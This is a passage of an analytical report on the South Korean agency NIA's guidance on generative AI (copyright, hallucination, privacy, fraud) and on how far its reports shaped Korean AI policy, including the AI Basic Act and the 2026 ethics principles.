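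They answer 24 questions on copyright, responsibility, false information, personal data and misuse. The first is from someone who made something new with generative AI and wants to know whether she can own the copyright.

Article 2 of Korea's Copyright Act defines a work as a creation that expresses human thoughts or feelings, and an author as the person who creates it. Korean courts have held that creativity requires some mental effort of the author's own. An AI has no mind, so it cannot make that effort. A picture that it generates automatically is therefore not a work in the legal sense and has no copyright, and the person who asked for it is not its author.

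A user can own what she adds to AI output, such as her repainting of the background in a generated picture of a tiger, or a story she writes around it. Some lawyers would go further and treat her as the author of the output itself if her instructions were specific and creative enough. NIA reported this view without adopting it, and said there was still no settled test for how much creativity a user must contribute.

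NIA supported this reading with a patent case. In June 2023 the Seoul Administrative Court refused to accept an AI as an inventor, on the grounds that invention presupposes human thought and that an AI is neither a natural nor a legal person. NIA expected the same reasoning to apply to authors. By that logic, Kim's report could list ChatGPT as a co-author, but ChatGPT would not legally be one.

OpenAI's terms transfer its rights in the output to the user, but OpenAI has no copyright to transfer. The user can therefore sell the tiger picture but can't stop anyone from copying it. If the picture closely resembles an existing illustration, the illustrator can still object, even though an AI made the picture and it has no copyright.

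This answer is clear, but the guidebook gives a different one twenty pages later. A reader asks whether her company can use an AI-generated logo in a pitch, and the reply is that current law leaves it unclear who owns the image. The reply even mentions the argument that the AI or its provider might own it, which the earlier answer had ruled out. Different specialists probably wrote the two answers without reconciling them. The second answer also advises that a note explaining what the AI and the human each did will practically prevent infringement, or at least reduce liability. This is doubtful, because the guidebook has just said that the central issue is how closely the image matches the original, which a note doesn't change.

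They were more realistic about errors than Kim had been in January. They attributed hallucination to the limits of the data and the algorithms, and didn't expect a solution soon. They told readers to check doubtful claims by searching and to compare several AI systems. Searching is the better check, because systems that learned from similar text can share a mistake. Their examples include two New York lawyers whom a judge fined 5,000 dollars for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

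NIA also warned users against entering identity numbers, card details, passwords or their employer's secrets into a chatbot, because the company running it may store conversations and use them for training. Employees at Samsung's chip division had reportedly entered program code and a recording of a meeting. Korea's privacy regulator had fined OpenAI 3.6 million won for failing to report a leak in which a fault showed some subscribers other people's names, email addresses and partial card details.

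NIA thought laws and compensation mostly help after the damage, and that prevention depends on users who know the risks. This gives users a lot of responsibility, yet NIA also admitted that ordinary people can't reliably tell a generated image or video from a real one, and ethical awareness won't fix that. Its advice is most useful when it gives people specific steps. Someone who has sent money after a call in what sounded like her mother's voice should immediately report it to the police, the financial regulator and the bank, so that the bank can freeze the receiving account before the thief empties it. If she hasn't sent the money yet, she should hang up and call her mother.

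## How far the reports influenced Korean AI policy

There is good evidence that NIA took part in policy work from 2023 onwards, but it is much harder to show that the reports led to any policy change.

### Reuse and citation

Kim (김) reused much of his ChatGPT report in *ChatGPT와 생성 AI가 가져올 문화예술의 미래* (2023) ("The future of culture and the arts that ChatGPT and generative AI will bring"), an article for the Korea Culture Information Service Agency. A note at the front acknowledges the NIA report. He kept his explanation of GPT models and his doubt about sustainable income, updated the account to cover GPT-4, and added ethics and energy use to his list of ChatGPT's limits.

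The part on the arts was new. In 2016 Korea's employment information service had put painters, writers and composers among the workers least likely to lose their jobs to automation, but 김 thought most of them were now at risk from generative AI. He also suggested connecting ChatGPT to a self-driving robot that guides visitors. His ideas reached another public agency through the article, but that agency printed a disclaimer that the views were the author's.

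Academic citations are slightly better evidence, because other people chose to use the report. *공공디자인 정책 결정에 ChatGPT의 활용 가능성에 관한 연구*, by 손동주 and 윤명한 (2023), examined whether ChatGPT could help officials make policy on public design, such as the design of streets and public facilities. They cited Kim for what ChatGPT is, what people can use it for, its adjustable style and its limits. Their own proposals were to train policymakers and designers, and to pass an ordinance on using AI in policy until national law covered it. They listed Kim's report as prior research, although it was a desk review.

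A Korean paper on AI ethics policy, which grew out of a 2022 project by KISDI and a university, also lists NIA's 2021 issue on UNESCO among its references. So people close to KISDI, which helped write the AI Ethics Standards, knew of NIA's comparison, but the reference doesn't show that they took any advice from it.

### The guidelines on AI in government

NIA's work on AI in government is stronger evidence. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol told officials to look for ways to use ChatGPT in their work. According to Asia Business Daily, he had asked it to write a New Year's address and thought the result was excellent. Kim was still finishing his report that month, and nothing suggests that it prompted the president. In June the government and NIA began a project to work out which public tasks suited generative AI and how to introduce it. They promised guidelines by the end of the year.

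Guidelines appeared about four months late. NIA and the Presidential Committee on Digital Platform Government published them in April 2024, according to *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (2025), a report by Chang, Lee and colleagues for two Korean digital-rights groups. The report doesn't connect the guidelines to the June project, but the subject and timing fit, and NIA worked on both.

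The guidelines cover large AI models and begin with five principles:

- adopt the private sector's latest technology promptly
- change procedures and office culture at the same time
- break down barriers between departments
- protect national security and citizens' rights
- follow the AI Ethics Standards of 2020

The procedure has six steps. A public body assesses how sensitive its data is, chooses between a private and a public cloud, and decides whether to use a general model or train one further. It then decides whether to buy a ready-made service or invite bids, sets targets for accuracy, response time and availability, and plans maintenance.

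Chang and colleagues welcomed the guidelines but found them introductory. Their main criticism was that rights and ethics appear among the principles but not in the procedure, and that the guidelines don't explain how to identify and reduce particular risks. This is a serious weakness, because an official could complete all six steps without asking whether the system wrongly turns some applicants away. The interior ministry's draft guide of April 2021 had included an ethics review at the planning stage, but the ministry had not adopted it by the end of 2024.

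NIA's name on the guidelines proves that it took part, but the advice may not have originated in its reports. NIA's 2023 report on the public sector warned against using generative AI for questions that involve personal information, but the interior ministry had already told officials in May 2023 not to enter personal data or confidential material into ChatGPT. The National Intelligence Service followed with security guidelines in June.

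Wider use of AI in government doesn't show that the guidelines worked either. Chang and colleagues cite a count by SPRi, the software policy institute, showing that public bodies' AI contracts rose from 107 in 2015 to 922 in 2022, before either the president's instruction or the guidelines. The OECD's *Leveraging AI for government transformation* reports that eight of thirteen Korean public institutions in a survey used AI for internal operations, and eight for services and policymaking. Thirteen institutions are too few to draw strong conclusions about the whole government, and the figures don't show why the institutions adopted AI.

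Other bodies have since added their own guidance. The privacy regulator, PIPC (2026), published guidelines in July on protecting personal information when public bodies introduce AI.

### The survey and the Digital Bill of Rights

In a list of its improvements for 2023, written for users of its services, NIA also said it had given ministries the results of its public survey so that policy could reflect public opinion. The list doesn't name any ministry that received the results or any decision that changed. The claim is believable, since passing on a survey is ordinary work for such an agency, but it is evidence that NIA tried to influence policy, not that it succeeded.

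NIA also made a bigger claim, that it had drawn up the Digital Bill of Rights, a statement of basic directions for a new "digital order", and that ministries would base their digital policies on it. The government's own description partly supports this. The OECD's *Implementation Plan for Nationwide Diffusion of AI into Everyday Life* (2025), a policy database entry submitted by Korea's national contact point, lists establishing the Bill as one of the plan's four aims, alongside ethics and trust, wider use of AI and international cooperation.

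The Bill was government policy. NIA very likely helped to prepare it, but an agency under two ministries can't set policy direction for the rest of the government. NIA credited the work to its digital inclusion division, not to the policy division that produces the reports, so the Bill is better evidence of NIA's influence than of the reports' influence.

### The 2021 recommendations and later policy

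Three later documents help show what became of NIA's 2021 advice. The AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed on 26 December 2024, is the only one that binds companies. Much of it promotes the industry through research, training and regional clusters. It also has rules for *high-impact AI*, meaning systems in certain fields that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Operators of such systems must take measures to make them safe and reliable. They must also tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI. Developers of models trained with more than a certain amount of computation must manage the risks.

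Article 35 of the Act requires only an effort to carry out an impact assessment. The Act also gives NIA its role as the AI Policy Center.

The February 2026 action plan, by the National AI Strategy Committee and the science ministry, is also the Basic Plan for 2026 to 2028 that the Act requires. It contains 99 tasks and 326 recommendations, with deadlines for the ministries responsible. The science ministry leads 121 of the recommendations and the education ministry 32. Ministries are supposed to carry them out, but the plan creates no duties for companies. Its twelve strategic fields include computing, talent, industry and defence, but not ethics or impact assessment.

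The plan's summary gives NIA no role, but the main text includes a measure involving AI Hub, an NIA project that supplies training data to developers. The science ministry is to propose a law requiring government-funded projects to register their training data there, unless it is sensitive or proprietary. This would affect NIA as AI Hub's operator, but has little to do with its ethics reports.

South Korea's ministries jointly issued the Korean AI Ethics Principles on 21 August 2026 under Article 27 of the AI Basic Act. The principles are voluntary and don't replace any law. The document sets out three values (human dignity, the public good of society and the sustainability of humanity) and seven principles: human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability, and transparency. NIA's policy centre, which had opened seven weeks earlier, may have helped,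 but the document names only the ministries as its issuers and doesn't mention NIA.

NIA's recommendations match these documents to very different degrees:

| NIA's advice in 2021 | Closest later measure | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Include human rights in impact assessment | Article 35 of the Act | A firm duty to assess |
| Cover AI in the public sector | The 2026 principles ask public bodies to disclose their AI use and not to pass responsibility to contractors | Legal force |
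| Follow up findings and keep monitoring | The 2026 principles ask the government to keep checking for discrimination in fields such as welfare and policing | Legal force, and a link to earlier assessments |
| Give the government power to obtain information | Article 40 of the Act lets the science minister demand documents and send investigators | A power to investigate when nobody yet suspects a violation |
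| Widen participation | The 2026 principles recognise a right of all stakeholders to take part in discussions | A guarantee that their views will count |
| Coordinate ministries | The Act puts a national AI committee under the president, and the action plan divides up the work | Little, at least on paper |
| Balance ethics and competitiveness | The purpose of the Act covers both rights and national competitiveness | A way to choose when they conflict |

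The most important match between NIA's proposals and the law is the power to obtain information, because it has legal force. But NIA wanted this power for assessment, whereas Article 40 grants it for enforcement, so the minister must suspect a violation before using it. A biased hiring system may show no outward sign of a violation, and a company that makes only a feeble effort at an impact assessment probably hasn't clearly broken Article 35.

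Participation has improved less than the principles suggest. The committee behind the action plan held about 100 meetings in three months, briefed 330 organisations and invited public comments. People had a chance to object, but the deadlines were short and the aim of making Korea one of the world's top three AI powers was already settled. An earlier presidential AI committee, set up in September 2024, had 30 members from outside government, none of them from civil society organisations, according to Chang and colleagues.

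Korean policy is still as vague about how to balance competing values as it was in 2021. The joint ministries (관계부처 합동) declined to rank the values and principles, and left the people involved to find a balance in each case. The action plan is more specific about copyright, where it favours AI developers over copyright owners. It would let developers use a work first and pay later if no market exists for licensing it and its owner hasn't refused.

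### Resemblance and influence

Most of the matches in the table would probably exist even if nobody in government had read NIA's report, so they are weak evidence of its influence. NIA based much of its advice on a comparison with UNESCO's Recommendation, which Korean officials could read for themselves. For example, the 2026 principles give sustainability and human intervention more prominence than the 2020 Standards did. Either NIA's comparison or UNESCO's own text could have encouraged this.

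Other Korean institutes gave similar advice in 2021. After the Iruda chatbot affair that January, SPRi described the EU's ethics guidelines and their list of more than 140 assessment items. It urged the government to consult stakeholders, work with other countries, and balance ethics against innovation. In November, five weeks before NIA's report, *인간과 인공지능(AI)의 공존을 위한 사회·윤리적 쟁점* (정도범 and 유화선, 2021), from the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information, suggested that Korea could set up a governance system to build social agreement on trustworthy AI. In August 2023, the National Human Rights Commission formally asked the speaker of the National Assembly to add human rights impact assessments to the AI bill.

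The commission is a more obvious source for Article 35 than NIA because it addressed the Assembly directly while the bill was under discussion. But Chang and colleagues say the Assembly completely ignored the commission's opinion.

One clear case of influence on the Act is its exemption for defence and national security systems, which, according to Chang and colleagues, was added at the request of the National Intelligence Service. No comparable record connects NIA's 2021 report to a provision of the Act.

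The science ministry funded NIA's research and, by Chang and colleagues' account, effectively controlled the content of the bill, so NIA's researchers could have advised the ministry privately. But NIA's most distinctive proposal was to strengthen the existing Article 56 assessment, whereas the AI Basic Act has a separate assessment that companies carry out themselves. The clearest continuation of the 2021 proposal is NIA's own series of trial assessments from 2023.

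### The dispute over the AI Basic Act

Civil society groups thought the Act did far too much for industry and too little for people harmed by AI. Chang and colleagues set out the criticism in detail. They took part in the dispute, so their account of the government's reasons comes from an opponent.

They considered the definition of high-impact AI too narrow and found it unclear whether it covers emotion recognition, systems that influence elections, or AI that courts and government agencies use to reach decisions. They also objected that the Act bans no uses of AI. The government replied that only the European Union had such bans and that bans could hold back industry. The first part of this reply is weak, since a ban may be sensible even if few countries have adopted it. The second part at least identifies a drawback, though Chang and colleagues report no estimate of its size.

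The government and both main parties also argued more generally that Korean AI companies needed support to compete. The ministry did drop a clause that would have permitted AI products first and regulated them later. Chang and colleagues say the final Act improved in other ways, such as by classifying AI that assesses schoolchildren as high-impact and giving affected people a right to file complaints.

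Their criticism of the remedies is harder to answer. A company that breaks its duties on high-impact AI is fined only if it then disobeys an order from the minister to correct the breach. People affected by a decision should get a meaningful explanation, as far as is technically and reasonably possible, but the Act has no specific provisions for compensating them or reversing the decision. Chang and colleagues describe a woman in Serbia who lost her welfare status because a system counted donations for her daughter's funeral as income. An explanation would have shown her the mistake, but it would not have restored her benefits.

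The government and the Assembly said that separate laws should regulate AI used for defence and national security. Chang and colleagues questioned when those laws would come, and pointed out that the Act could have covered such systems in the meantime.

Several of NIA's 2021 recommendations support the critics. Stronger human rights assessments would help find harmful systems, broader powers to obtain information would make those assessments harder to evade, and wider participation might have let the critics be heard earlier. The call to cover the public sector is also relevant to the critics' doubts about AI in courts and government agencies. But NIA's main recommendations did not include banning any use of AI or compensating its victims, and its advice to balance ethics with competitiveness is close to the government's defence of the Act.

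The 2026 principles go further than NIA did on remedies. 관계부처 합동 asked AI suppliers to give injured people a quick way to seek redress, and asked the government to create the systems to support it. The principles are voluntary, so if a supplier refuses, the injured person would have to rely on a complaint to the ministry or on other Korean law.
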